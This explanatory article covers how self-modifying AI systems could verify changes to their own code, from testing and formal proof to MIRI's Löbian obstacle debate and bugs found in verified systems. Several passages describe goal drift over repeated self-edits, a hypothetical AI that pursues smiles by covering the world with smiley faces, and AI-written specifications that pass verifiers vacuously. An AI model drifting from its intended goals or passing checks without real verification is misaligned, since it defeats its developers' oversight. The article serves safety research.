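# Whether an AI can verify changes to its own code without proof, and how much error would remain

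## What does it mean for an AI to verify a change to its own code?

Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own code, training procedure, weights or surrounding software, and that governs its later behaviour. Researchers have discussed such systems since the 1960s and have begun to build working ones with large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and code.

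An AI that changes its own code needs a way to decide which changes to keep. A change may contain a mistake, and because the changed code helps to produce the next change, the mistake can spread. Verifying a change means gathering evidence, before adopting it, that the changed code meets its specification, a statement of what the code should do. The checker, which decides whether to adopt the change, may be a set of tests, a model that reads the code, a program that checks proofs, or a combination of these. An acceptance rule fixes in advance how much evidence a change needs. A false acceptance occurs when the checker accepts a faulty change.

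### What a system can change

The core of a modern AI system is a model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. The ordinary software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can use and the workflow that links its steps. The training code, which produces the weights, is a separate program.

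Scaffolding is plain text and code, so a language model can edit it directly. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one system, Live-SWE-Agent, that rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. Anthropic gives each new version of its model Claude a standard exercise in editing training code. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic cautions that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Anthropic has also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to change another model's weights, by further training an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 to correct faults in its alignment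 (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend).

The evidence needed to verify a change depends on exactly what the system adopts. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the example of a system that proposes a lower learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), trains a copy of itself at that rate and sees higher accuracy. If the system installs that copy, the relevant evidence is how the copy scores on fresh examples. Adopting the lower rate for all future training calls for several fresh training runs, since a single good run may be partly due to chance.

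*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent, a language model with tools for writing and running code, that edits the Python code of its own scaffolding. Its original editing tool could only display or overwrite entire files. In each round, an agent analyses the logs of its earlier attempts at programming tasks and proposes a feature to add. The agent then receives the proposal as a task and writes the feature into its own codebase. One such change added a tool that displays selected lines and replaces a chosen piece of text. A modified agent must then compile and show on ten programming tasks that it can still edit code. If it can, it joins a store of agents from which later versions descend, and those versions use the new tool to make their own modifications.

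### Four ways to check one function

Part of such a tool might look like this (an invented example):

```python
def view(lines, start, end):
    return lines[start-1:end]
```

The specification, in words, is that the function returns the lines from number `start` to number `end`, both included, counting from 1.

Testing means running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. For a file with the four lines a, b, c and d, a request for lines 2 to 3 should return b and c. The code does this, but so does a faulty version that ends in `lines[start-1:start+1]`, which ignores `end` and never returns more than two lines. A test on lines 1 to 4 would expose the fault. Because each test checks only one input, confidence about all the others is extrapolation.

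Informal reasoning is an argument in ordinary language that the code is correct, with no machine check of its steps. A reviewer might argue that the function is correct because Python counts from 0, which puts line number `start` at position `start-1`, and because a slice stops just before its upper limit, so an upper limit of `end` includes line number `end`. This argument covers every file at once, but it fails if the agent asks for lines 0 to 3. The lower limit is then −1, which in Python means the last element, so the function returns nothing for the four-line file.

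In semi-formal reasoning, the reviewer must argue in a fixed structure of premises, execution traces and a conclusion. The reviewer would have to write down the premise that `start` is at least 1, and would be more likely to notice that nothing in the code guarantees it. If the reviewer also states a confidence level, its value depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the reviewer is right. A well-calibrated reviewer who claims 90% confidence in each of a hundred verdicts is right about ninety times.

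A formal proof is a machine-checkable derivation showing that code meets a formal specification. Here the specification could require that, for every list L of n lines and all whole numbers s and e with 1 ≤ s ≤ e ≤ n, the result has e − s + 1 elements and its element i (counting from 0) is L[s − 1 + i]. By the definition of a slice, whenever 0 ≤ a ≤ b ≤ n, L[a:b] has b − a elements and its element i is L[a + i]. Setting a = s − 1 and b = e gives both parts of the specification. A proof checker can confirm every step. The proof covers all files and all requests within the stated range, but not a request that starts at line 0, which is outside that range.

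### Three measures of error

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 200 are faulty. Its checker accepts 760 of the 800 sound changes and 20 of the 200 faulty ones. The residual error rate is the share of accepted changes that are faulty, which here is 20 out of 780, or about 2.6%. This is lower than the share of faulty changes the checker accepted, which is 10%, and it depends on how many of the proposals are faulty as well as on the checker. If half of the 1,000 proposals had been faulty, the same checker would have accepted 475 sound changes and 50 faulty ones, for a residual error rate of about 9.5%.

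A program's failure rate is the probability that it fails on a given use. This rate depends on the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the program meets in practice. If the `view` function ought to report an error when a request starts at line 0, it contains a fault, because it doesn't report one. If the agent makes such a request once in 2,000 calls, the failure rate is 0.05%, but the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 independent calls is 99.3%. The same code would have a much higher failure rate with an agent that habitually counted lines from 0.

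A program can therefore have a low failure rate and still contain a fault. The probability of perfection is the probability that a program has no fault that could ever cause the kind of failure in question. For a change drawn at random from the 780 accepted above, this probability is 760 out of 780, or 97.4%.

Over a sequence of changes, the total error is the probability that the checker accepts at least one faulty change. If each accepted change independently has a probability r of being faulty, the total error after n accepted changes is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 2.6%, the total error is about 93% after 100 changes. If r is 0.1%, it is 9.5% after 100 changes and 63% after 1,000. Keeping the total error below 5% over 100 changes requires a residual error rate r of at most about 1 in 2,000. This measure is strict because it counts trivial faults, and faults that later changes repair, the same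 as disastrous ones.

### Proof first: the Gödel machine

The appeal of proof is that it promises to keep even a very long sequence free of such mistakes. The classic design on this principle is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. It is a theoretical construction. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, possibly a poor one, and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms, statements that it takes as given, about its hardware, its own initial program, its environment and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward that the machine can expect from the present step t to the end of its life T:

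u = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) ]

Here r is the reward at each step, and E is the expected value given the state of the machine and its environment.

The proof searcher tries many small programs that write proofs. It looks for a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof about that rewrite. The programs' instructions can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so an incorrect theorem cannot enter the proof. The search ends when the last line of a proof states, in essence, that running *switchprog* now brings higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs *switchprog*, which may overwrite any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

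"Leaving the software as it is" includes continuing to search for better rewrites. The proof must therefore show that switching now is better than waiting, so the machine does not simply take the first small gain it finds. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search strategy. But the machine must also reject any improvement it cannot prove, however large. Zhang and colleagues think this makes the approach unworkable in practice. For example, an extra testing tool may help one coding agent and hinder another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. Without restrictive assumptions, they see no way to prove in advance which will happen.

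### Trial first: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the self-rewriting but replaces proof with experiment. Its language model stays frozen, so the agent can change only its own tools, prompts and workflow. The system starts with one agent in an archive. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few working offspring, though every agent has some chance of being picked. The parent modifies itself as described for the editing tool, and the system tests the result in stages.

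On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source software, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. It attempts another 140 only if it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and Anthropic reports that newer models have since saturated SWE-bench, so the gain over the starting agent is more informative than the final score.

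The test for entering the archive is weak. Zhang and colleagues keep every variant that compiles and can still edit code, and scores mainly influence which variants become parents. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. The archive makes it possible to tolerate such setbacks. When the researchers removed it and always built on the latest working version, one poor modification made later improvements harder.

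A good score also doesn't verify any particular piece of code. An agent could solve half of SWE-bench with the line 0 fault still in its `view` function. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, but they warn that a change could raise the score while introducing a vulnerability or unwanted behaviour. They also prevented the agent from changing the archive or how parents are chosen. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), later systems such as Hyperagents make the procedure that generates modifications editable too. As a middle ground between proof and simple trial, Wu and colleagues use a statistical test meant to bound the chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement.

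### How much of this already happens

Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged to production in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. These lines include work such as repairs to API errors, so the figure does not strictly measure self-modification. Anthropic describes its engineers as "directing and reviewing" rather than typing. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck.

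Claude therefore does part of the checking too, as an automated reviewer that now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that this kind of review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That figure does not measure how many sound changes the reviewer would have wrongly flagged.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers research as well as code, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" refers to AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than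 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, with AL3 meaning that the AI does large chunks under close human direction. None of it had reached AL5, where, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement.

All of these figures are Anthropic's own. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. The evaluation organisation METR had extensive access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

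## Why was proof thought to be necessary?

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires proof so that every rewrite will be the best one available. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted something like proof for safety. He expected an AI that could do AI research to improve itself repeatedly until it far surpassed human ability, and he wanted its goals to survive every rewrite. In an early post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described how this could go wrong. An AI makes haphazard changes to itself, each an improvement on balance, while its values drift. Once it can guarantee its further changes, its values stay fixed wherever they have ended up. He wanted techniques whose guarantee would last through "a billion sequential self-modifications".

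### The argument from a billion modifications

Yudkowsky explained the reasoning in 2012, in reply to critics who thought MIRI was chasing perfect safety and who preferred rougher safeguards with a fair chance of working. If each self-modification carries its own small chance of corrupting the system's goals, corruption becomes almost certain over a billion modifications. Yudkowsky thought that a designer who was content with a method that seemed 40% likely to work would never examine it closely enough to see that its real chance of success was close to zero.

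Yudkowsky (2013) stated the requirement more exactly in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. The total probability of catastrophe should have no significant "conditionally independent component" for each modification. This component is the risk that remains in a modification even when all the assumptions it shares with the others are true. Testing leaves such a risk because each new modification is another chance for the tests to miss something. Yudkowsky argued that proofs are as strong as their axioms. If the axioms are true, the billionth proved modification is no riskier than the first. Many modifications may fail if the axioms are false, but the designer takes that risk only once. If there is a 1% chance that the axioms are wrong and no other source of error, the total risk is 1% after one modification and still 1% after a billion.

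Yudkowsky did not claim that proof brings certainty. In 2012 he wrote that his approach was "not 100% safe", only that ignoring it guaranteed failure. The 2013 post limits the argument to certain stages of development and to changes that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents or interprets the system's goals. He reasoned that in the early stages, self-modification takes place inside a computer chip, which behaves so predictably that theorems about it are worth having. He did not require an AI to prove theorems about the outside world in the same way.

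In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript of a meeting between MIRI and some of its critics, Yudkowsky explained why he singled out goals. An AI with badly wrong beliefs makes bad predictions, so the parts of the system that still work can detect the fault. If a change alters a tenth of its utility function, there is no failed prediction from which the other nine tenths could detect it. Yudkowsky was therefore fairly relaxed about adding a vision module trained by ordinary statistical learning to a safe AI, but far more worried about any component that directly controlled how the system modified itself.

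*Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (Muehlhauser, 2013) is an interview with a Bristol University researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops. Fallenstein calculated that a risk of failure below one in 100 billion per rewrite would be enough for a 99% chance of success over billions of rewrites. (For exactly one billion independent rewrites, a risk of one in 100 billion gives 99.0%.) She did not think experiments could provide that confidence, because an early rewrite has to keep producing the intended results after the AI has become vastly more capable, and nobody can simulate those conditions without already having that capability. She concluded that machine-checked proof was the only known way to become confident enough.

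Fallenstein expected such proofs to describe an ideal computer, with error correction and probabilistic reasoning handling faults in real hardware, such as a cosmic ray flipping a transistor. Luke Muehlhauser, who interviewed her, objected that formal verification scales badly because the computation becomes intractable and people must spend many hours writing the specification. She replied that future AIs would not tire of tedious proofs, and that designers could build them to think about code in a form that translates easily into proof. The argument depends on this prediction about systems that did not exist, because if proof is the only method that meets the standard and it does not scale, a careful AI would have to leave its most important code unchanged.

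### Could statistics give the same assurance?

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, doubted that proof was either necessary or feasible, though he was not highly confident. In reply to the 2013 post, he pointed out that some statistical methods produce statements such as "the probability of a failure existing is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰", and asked why that would not be sufficient. He also thought MIRI treated self-modification too much as a separate topic, since almost any learning algorithm modifies itself.

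Yudkowsky asked what method could produce such a figure for a general optimisation problem without trying 10¹⁰⁰ examples. He granted that it is possible in special mathematical cases, where each trial has an independent 50% chance of detecting an object that lacks some property. One example is the Solovay–Strassen test for prime numbers. A composite number fails each random trial with a probability of at least one half, so its chance of passing 333 trials is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most changes to an AI have no such structure. Yudkowsky added that even with 10¹⁰⁰ samples, the guarantee would be only as strong as the belief that the samples came from exactly the distribution the system would meet in the world, "down to the 100th decimal place".

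Steinhardt answered that it depends on the kind of guarantee. With independent or nearly independent samples, he could state with that level of confidence that two averages differ by at most 0.01, using far fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, supports his claim. It implies that about 1.2 million independent tests are enough to estimate the average of scores between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, with a probability of error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

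But the tiny number in that guarantee is the probability that the estimate is off by more than 0.01, not the probability of a catastrophe. A fault that occurs once in ten million uses barely changes the average, and 1.2 million tests would probably miss it. Steinhardt's method works very well for showing that a change improves typical performance, but Yudkowsky was asking about rare disasters, where the number of tests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the failure rate.

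Steinhardt also replied that nobody can prove anything about a problem with no structure. If a problem has enough structure for a strong proof, he saw no reason to assume that it has none that statistics could use. Yudkowsky's response shows that he cared little about proof for its own sake. He conceded that if statistical techniques "whose assumptions are true" could deliver a conditionally independent failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per modification, he would take it "and not be picky about the source". But he expected the assumptions to be the problem. The only way he knew to reach such a low probability was to reason logically about transistors with low individual failure rates, and to prove that the whole program would still work if any single instruction went wrong.

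The figure of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is also much stricter than his argument requires, since a billion steps require only about 10⁻¹¹. Another participant observed that a theorem prover running on ordinary hardware fails far more often than once in 10¹⁰⁰ runs, so proof would not meet the stricter figure in practice either.

The two men took up the question again at the meeting that Open Philanthropy recorded in October 2013. Yudkowsky said that he trusted a statistical guarantee to mean exactly what it states. If someone draws 1,000 times from a barrel whose contents never change and sees no failure, he would trust the next draw to be about as safe as the record suggests. A real-world trial after 10,000 simulated ones is different, because it does not come from the same barrel. He gave the example of an AI that makes people happy only because it has no other way to make them smile. Its programmers see happiness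 10,000 times in a row. Once the AI can produce smiles directly, for instance by covering the world with smiley faces, it stops making people happy, although its goal has not changed.

Steinhardt found this AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". He argued that the world changes constantly, so a system that could not cope with change would never become powerful. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, suggested that safety and competence might go together, so that many dangerous designs would fail before they could do harm. Yudkowsky replied that although a safe AI has to work, an AI can work without being safe. In his example, the AI understands the world well, but its programmers have misunderstood the AI.

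According to Amodei's summary of the disagreement, everyone agreed that predicting the behaviour of a general AI is much harder than verifying the software of a Mars rover, but Yudkowsky wanted to respond by trying harder for formal guarantees and Steinhardt by thinking in more statistical terms. Yudkowsky accepted this summary with a qualification, since he thought the formal systems then in use were a poor fit for the outside world. He hoped to prove theorems about the AI's reasoning, for example that it would keep approximating sound probabilistic reasoning after each modification. Its conclusions about the world would remain uncertain.

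### Steinhardt's martingale proposal

Steinhardt also proposed using a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value, so that each step could carry some risk without the risks adding up. In a martingale, a chance of moving away from failure balances a chance of moving towards it.

Fallenstein worked out what this could mean. Let X(t) be a measure of how sound the system is at time t, between 0 and 1, with 0 meaning a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose that the system only makes changes for which the expected next value is at least as high as the present one:

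E[ X(t+1) | what is known at time t ] ≥ X(t)

The same inequality then holds for any later time t′. Since X never exceeds 1, its expected value cannot be larger than the probability that it is above 0. Therefore:

P( X(t′) > 0 ) ≥ E[ X(t′) ] ≥ X(t)

A system that starts at 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over any period, however long. (Strictly, a process whose expected value may rise is a submartingale, as Steinhardt pointed out.)

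Fallenstein thought this described the goal but gave no method for reaching it, and a short calculation supports her. If each step has a fixed, independent chance p of dropping X to 0, then X must rise on average by a factor of 1/(1 − p) whenever the system survives, or the expected value will fall. X cannot rise above 1, so the rule must eventually block further changes. If X starts at 0.99 and p is one in a million, that happens after about 10,000 steps. The inequality rules out the steady independent risk that Yudkowsky worried about, but it gives a system no way to recognise changes free of that risk.

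Steinhardt still thought the reformulation was useful. It suggests, for example, that a system should take a risk only when it expects to learn something that will lower later risks by at least as much. Yudkowsky asked where the initial probabilities would come from, since he thought every change of context would break a guarantee based on testing. Steinhardt answered that some statistical tests do not need independent samples from one unchanging distribution. Such tests exist, but they depend on other assumptions, and neither man named any that would hold for an AI much more capable than the one tested.

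### A brain that edits itself

Steinhardt asked why an AI should need proofs when people make plans, predict one another's behaviour and change their habits without proving theorems. Fallenstein answered with a thought experiment about a whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain detailed enough to think as its owner does. In it, an emulation of Steinhardt sets out to become superintelligent while keeping its values, so that it can save the world. It tries to make billions of changes to itself, most of them small, and uses careful but imperfect human reasoning to decide which are safe.

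She predicted that the emulation would either fail, by ending up with very different values or ceasing to function, or never make the billion changes, because it would think hard about how much confidence each one required and find that ordinary reasoning could not provide that confidence. The only way she knew for it to become confident enough about most of the changes was formally verified proof. She added that a convincing case for the opposite prediction would change her view of how much the logical work mattered.

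The second outcome weakens the premise of a billion self-modifications, since nothing forces a system to make that many. An emulation that stopped after a thousand well-chosen changes, each with a one in 100,000 risk of failure, would still have a 99% chance of success. Fallenstein could answer that a thousand small edits would not produce a superintelligence, or that a less careful rival would overtake the emulation, but neither claim follows from the arithmetic. The thought experiment also includes no measured error rate. It shows what the two researchers expected, and no experiment in 2013 could have settled which of them was right.

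Steinhardt's main objection was that the case for MIRI's approach was very abstract. He argued that good practice calls for concrete examples, and that the ones he knew pointed in "the squarely opposite direction". They came from his own work on AI and verification, and from his colleagues' work on program analysis (automatically deriving facts about what a program can do). No algorithm can decide every interesting question about every program, yet program analysts verify complicated systems all the time. They can do this because they choose programs and properties that are easy to analyse, and an AI choosing its own modifications would have the same freedom.

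In his sketch, a program repeatedly chooses an action, updates its model of the world and calculates a utility. A proposed modification replaces the function that chooses actions, and the AI tries to show that from some point on the new function will always yield higher utility. To do this, it divides the possible states of the world into a finite number of regions, and records a transition from one region to another whenever any state in the first could lead to any state in the second. An algorithm can then check every path through this finite model. The model includes everything the real program can do, so a property that holds along every path also holds for the program. But the model also includes some paths that the program never takes, so the check will reject some sound changes.

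Steinhardt's example is itself a method of proof. He was arguing that practical proofs can avoid the logical difficulty MIRI was working on.

Fallenstein replied that such methods examine a particular program in detail, line by line if necessary. MIRI's problem concerned a program that writes another, which writes another, and so on for a million generations. The first AI cannot check the millionth, because a much more intelligent AI will have designed it using principles the first does not understand. The first AI has to rely on a general argument that each version builds only safe successors.

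Steinhardt eventually accepted, with some reservations, Fallenstein's summary of their disagreement. He thought human reasoning made it likely that a similar form of reasoning exists that avoids the difficulty and is still safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein could imagine this but thought it unlikely, and she did not see how researchers would find it.

### The Löbian obstacle

The difficulty takes its name from the logician Martin Löb. Consider an AI that acts only when it has a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Write S(a) for "action a is safe" and □S(a) for "there is a proof of S(a) in T". The AI is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system T. It might reason as follows:

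1. The successor takes an action a only if it has found a proof in T that a is safe.
2. So if the successor takes action a, then □S(a).
3. If □S(a), then S(a): whatever T proves safe really is safe.
4. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

The AI can establish the first two steps by reading the successor's code. The designers chose T because they trust its proofs, but the AI has to carry out the whole argument inside T, where Löb's theorem blocks the third step. By this theorem, if T proves "□A implies A" for some statement A, then T also proves A. T can therefore prove step 3 for a given action only if it can already prove directly that the action is safe.

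The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L that amounts to "if there is a proof of this sentence in T, then A". Any formal system with enough arithmetic contains such sentences. Suppose that T proves "□A implies A". A proof of L in T yields a proof of "□L implies A", because the two statements are equivalent. It also yields a proof of □L, because whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. Together these give a proof of A. This reasoning can be carried out within T, so T proves "□L implies □A". By the initial assumption, T then also proves "□L implies A", which is equivalent to L. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and A follows from □L and "□L implies A".

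An AI that could apply step 3 to its own system for every possible action could prove every action safe, including disastrous ones. The mathematician Nik Weaver described the general difficulty in another interview with Muehlhauser. Someone who reasons within a fixed set of axioms usually cannot deduce that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable from those axioms. If A is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

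The AI could try to prove in advance that each of its successor's actions is safe. That would require it to foresee what a more intelligent system will do, which removes most of the reason for building one. The AI could instead give its successor a weaker proof system than its own, since a stronger system can prove a weaker one reliable. But each generation would have less mathematical power than the last, and the chain would end after a fixed number of steps.

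Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle. One adds an unspecified whole number k to the proof system, with a new axiom that if k is above 0 and a statement has a proof, then the statement holds with k − 1 in place of k. When a successor proves that an action is safe for k steps, its parent can conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps. Seen from outside the system, k can be arbitrarily large, so the chain of successors never has to end. But it is unclear what k would mean to an AI that held these beliefs. In another construction, each system trusts the next in an endless series, but the first system also proves that standard set theory is inconsistent.

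The abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* describes the underlying puzzles as "only partially addressed". It leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide whether to modify itself. Such results would also have to be turned into software. Open Philanthropy quotes an outside reviewer who noted that one formalised proof system apparently lacked an executable checker, which self-updating programs would need.

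The obstacle affects only some self-modifications. If an AI replaces a slow sorting routine with a fast one, it can prove that both return the same output for every input. That proof is enough under a rule that only requires the new version to behave as well as the old one, and the AI does not have to consider whether its own proof system is reliable. The obstacle arises when the successor will do new things based on its own reasoning. These changes matter most for a system meant to become more intelligent than its designers.

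### Does informal reasoning avoid the obstacle?

Löb's theorem applies to a reasoner that derives everything from a fixed set of axioms. A person who trusts a colleague's mathematics doesn't reason this way, and Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning avoids the obstacle, but she objected that it isn't reliable enough. In the interview with Muehlhauser, she also warned that switching to probabilities might not remove the problem, because simple forms of probabilistic reasoning about oneself produce similar paradoxes.

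*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later showed that a reasoner can trust itself in a weaker sense. The reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and revises the probabilities each day. These probabilities are treated as prices in a betting market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The central requirement is that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Many desirable properties follow, because some trader could profit from a reasoner that kept making the same kind of mistake.

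One of these properties is self-trust. If the reasoner supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, then on that supposition it should now give the statement a probability of roughly 90% or more. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because a sharp one would allow paradoxical sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities. This property is a probabilistic counterpart of step 3, and it is consistent. An AI could therefore, in principle, have good reason to rely on a later version's judgement without proving it correct.

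The guarantee holds only in the limit. The reasoner would still meet the requirement if its probabilities on any finite number of days were replaced with arbitrary ones, so it could be wrong about every one of its first billion modifications. There is also no general way to calculate how long its probabilities will take to become accurate. Such a calculation would yield an algorithm that separates all provable statements from all refutable ones, and logicians have shown that no such algorithm exists. *Logical Induction* therefore answers the objection that a reasoner cannot coherently trust itself without proof, but it does not give a remaining error rate for any actual sequence of changes.

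### Proposals to test instead

Other researchers thought MIRI was wrong to assume that a self-modifying AI must use formal logic to reason about its successors. A critic of the 2013 post argued that the Löbian obstacle arises only under this assumption, and that the AI could run its successors in simulation instead. He pointed to GOLEM (Goal-Oriented Learning Meta-Architecture), a design by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. In GOLEM, one component searches for new versions of the program that controls the system. Another uses a predictive model learned from past experience to estimate how well each candidate would achieve the system's goals. The system installs a candidate that appears to do better than the current program. Goertzel argued carefully but informally that such a system could become much more intelligent and still keep its original goals.

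GOLEM never has to prove that its own proofs are reliable, so it avoids the obstacle. But its tests are only as accurate as its predictive model, which is based on a world in which the improved system has not yet acted. This is the change of context that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein described. GOLEM could work well for modest changes, whose effects resemble those of earlier ones, and be least reliable for changes that alter the system most.

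Schmidhuber had invented the Gödel machine, but *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber, 2016) treated the focus on proof as a distraction from the practical questions of where good modifications come from and how a system learns to judge them. It proposed a more gradual approach, "experience-based AI", in which a system grows through many small additions to its knowledge. Each addition is tentative. The system can reverse it, and rates it higher or lower as experience accumulates. The designers act much like teachers, choosing what the system encounters and testing how well it has understood before they trust it with more.

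This approach challenges the assumption that one false acceptance is fatal. A system that adds a faulty rule may notice the poor results and remove it, so the error need not remain for the next billion steps. The Darwin Gödel Machine can similarly return to older agents in its archive after a bad modification. However, reversal helps only if the fault shows up in the system's experience and leaves intact the parts that would detect and undo it. A faulty editing tool usually meets both conditions, but a change to the system's goals, the kind of change for which Yudkowsky wanted proof, may meet neither.

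## How much error does a proof leave?

A formal proof shows that code meets its specification, provided that everything the proof assumes is true. Engineers call the parts that a proof relies on the trusted computing base. They include the specification, the proof checker, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, the libraries, operating system and hardware that the program runs on, and any unverified code that connects it to the outside world. A mistake in any of these can leave a fault in the program even if every step of the proof is valid.

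### Bugs in verified systems

Two older studies looked for such mistakes. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and must stay consistent even when machines crash or messages go missing. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool disrupted the network and disk, for instance by duplicating messages. They found 16 bugs in just over eight months.

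Eleven of the bugs affected the shim layer, which links the verified code to the network and the disk. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would return a client's whole request, so it failed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar used a library function that kept a fragment of a message after a failed send and could later attach it to another message. Another Verdi bug arose in code generated from a verified function. The function called itself so many times that it ran out of memory, and the proof did not cover memory limits.

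Three bugs were in the verification tools. One IronFleet tool stopped reading the verifier's output after the first message, so it missed a second message reporting that the prover had crashed. It then reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. IronFleet's download package contained incompatible libraries that made the prover crash.

The other two were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request exactly once, although the code did. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this behavior by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers already knew of the omission and did not regard it as a bug. In Chapar, an example client checked a condition that the previous line had already established, so the check could never fail.

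None of the 16 bugs was in the protocols that keep the servers consistent, which are notoriously hard to implement and which the proofs covered. Fonseca and colleagues found 12 protocol bugs among 555 bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems. They attribute the difference to redundancy, because a verified component can fail only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that hides it. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. The study also excluded hardware, the operating system and the core of the verifier.

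Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, had found a similar pattern. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two of the most widely used.

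CompCert, the only verified compiler among the 11, had six bugs in its unverified front end that silently produced wrong code. Two more bugs came from an incomplete model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted the 16-bit limit on one instruction field, so CompCert generated numbers that were too large for it. The assembler, which runs next, caught the error. CompCert's main developer then extended the verified part of the compiler. In early 2011, the development version was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. This result does not cover floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, because Csmith did not generate programs that used them.

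Neither study gives a residual error rate, because both searched a few large programs for bugs instead of sampling many accepted ones. Recent work on AI-written code comes closer to giving such a rate.

### When an AI writes the specification

People wrote the specifications for IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A self-modifying system would probably have to write its own, often a new one for each change. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it, and the verifier reported no errors. But the specification requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, so a method that returned Q for every input would also satisfy it. The specification also excludes inputs such as the plus sign, which the method handles correctly.

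In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how often verified programs have no meaningful specification. They reproduced a published method in which a model, here Claude Opus 4.7, writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On 164 short problems, with ten attempts at each, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% had no postcondition, the part of a specification that states what must be true of the result. The verifier had proved, for example, that these programs terminate, but no general claim about their answers. A likely cause is that the example in the published prompt had no postcondition either.

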